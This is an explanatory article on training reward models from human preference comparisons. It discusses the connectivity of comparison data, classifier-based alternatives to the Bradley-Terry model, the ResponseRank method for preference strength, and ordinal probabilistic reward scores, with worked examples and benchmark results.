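In the earlier example of Boston and Vienna, suppose the test photographs are split equally between the cities and g is f with 5 added to every Vienna score. If nobody compared the two cities, the connectivity is zero. If one pair in a thousand links the cities, the ratio is 0.025 / 6.25 = 0.004, so the connectivity is at most 0.004. Pairing all the photographs at random gives a connectivity of 2.

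In simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but it could also be poor when connectivity was high. Choosing pairs to increase connectivity helped only when margins were already large enough.

The researchers also tested four real datasets. For each, they used 10,000 pairs to train a simple scoring layer on top of the same frozen language model. They tested all four layers on pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot replies to general requests. PKU-SafeRLHF and much of HH-RLHF focus on safety.

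| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (ten-thousandths) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margin but the highest connectivity, and it beat both safety datasets. UltraFeedback did best, with the largest margin and fairly high connectivity. These results fit the theory, but four datasets are too few to separate the effects of two properties. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of matching the test data, and PKU-SafeRLHF was slightly more accurate than HH-RLHF despite having a smaller margin and about a quarter of the connectivity.

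The test labels came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model rather than with people. Even so, the SHP result helps explain a finding by Banerjee and colleagues that chatbots became less helpful after training on SHP. They could not tell whether the labels or the style of the Reddit comments caused this. Here SHP was used only to train a scoring function, which matched the test labels for chatbot replies more often than one trained on HH-RLHF. This suggests that the style of the comments was a large part of the problem.

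### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that to pick the best reply, a reward model only has to put replies in the right order, a property they call order consistency. It doesn't need accurate probabilities. Any increasing function of the true scores would give the right order, and the Bradley-Terry loss is only one way to learn such a function.

Their alternative labels each chosen reply a win and each rejected reply a loss, treats the two as separate examples, and trains an ordinary classifier to tell wins from losses. A reply's score is the logarithm of its predicted odds of a win. Developers can use any standard classifier, including decision trees.

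With equal numbers of wins and losses, an ideal classifier trained this way learns ln(p₊(y) / p₋(y)), which equals the Bradley-Terry score when winners and losers are independent. Otherwise the two can differ, because the classifier ignores the quality of the replies each one was compared with. A good reply compared only with excellent ones usually loses, so the classifier would underrate it. This could happen with HH-RLHF's later tranches, in which both replies tended to be better.

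Across more than 12,000 training runs with simulated labels, the classifiers generally picked better replies than the Bradley-Terry models. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human labels are probably wrong more often than that, perhaps about a quarter of the time in HH-RLHF. But the simulations paired each reply with a random one from the same language model, which suits a method that ignores what each reply was compared with.

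Sun and colleagues tested their models by picking the best of 500 replies, which requires only the order of the scores, but RLHF averages scores, so how far apart they are also matters. Suppose one way of answering always scores 1, and another scores 3 half the time and 0 the other half. The second has the higher average, 1.5. Changing every 3 to 1.5 keeps the scores in the same order but lowers that average to 0.75, so training would now favour the first. Kaufmann and colleagues make the same point about choosing between a safe action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic.

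The sizes of the gaps between scores also matter when developers add a helpfulness score to a harmlessness score, or when a planner wants to know what share of people would find one street safer than another. The planner needs well-calibrated probabilities. Developers who combine scores may also need to know how much people care about a difference, which can't be read from their choices. Nearly everyone would choose 11 dollars over 10, so the model would put a wide gap between them even if people cared little about the extra dollar.

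### Learning how strong a preference is

Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, learns from evidence about the strength of each preference as well as its direction. It sorts a group of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains the scoring function to produce gaps in the same order. For two comparisons with gaps d₁ and d₂, the first of them stronger, the loss is

−ln[e^(d₁) / (e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) + 1)] − ln[e^(d₂) / (e^(d₂) + 1)].

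This is Luce's choice rule applied twice, with the 1 standing for a gap of zero. The loss is lower when both gaps are positive and the first is larger. With gaps of 1.7 and 0.5, the loss is 0.87. Swapping the gaps raises it to 1.76, while the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.64 either way. A group with only one comparison gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can mix data with and without strength information.

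The researchers tested several signs of how strong a preference was on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of chatbot replies. Ranking pairs by how many of the four agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over a Bradley-Terry model, and matched that model's result with about 30% fewer pairs. Annotators' statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response times did not help, possibly because annotators were also filling in other answers.

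Measuring agreement requires several judgements of every pair, and HH-RLHF and most of Place Pulse 2.0 have only one. A Bradley-Terry model trained on all four votes separately would also learn from split votes, making it a stronger baseline. ResponseRank discards ties, although they could mark the weakest preferences.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) aims for scores with a fixed meaning. Its model reads one reply at a time and gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, taken from the language model's probabilities for those digits. The chance that one reply beats another is the chance that its rating is higher. If reply A has a 70% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 5, while reply B has a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 4, then A beats B with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. The final score is the average rating, 7.1 for A and 5.2 for B.

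Choices alone still wouldn't determine the scale, because raising both replies' ratings by one leaves the 82% unchanged. The researchers therefore labelled some replies as bad, normal or good, and trained the model to rate them 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9. These labels apply the same standard to every prompt, so they can also determine the offsets between prompts.

The labels improved calibration, reducing the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points. The untrained language model had a gap of 26.7 points, but the researchers did not report the gap for a Bradley-Terry model, which would have been the more useful comparison. In a separate test with the same language model, training with the new loss gave accuracy 1.1 to 2.1 points higher than training with the Bradley-Terry loss.

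The labels had a mixed effect on accuracy. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of verifiably correct answers but fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. The researchers blame errors in the labels, which mostly came from an AI model and were lightly corrected by people. With careful human labels for role-playing conversations, the average score across four measures rose from 68.1% to 70.2%. Getting a fixed scale therefore means asking people for ratings again, though only on three levels and for some of the replies.
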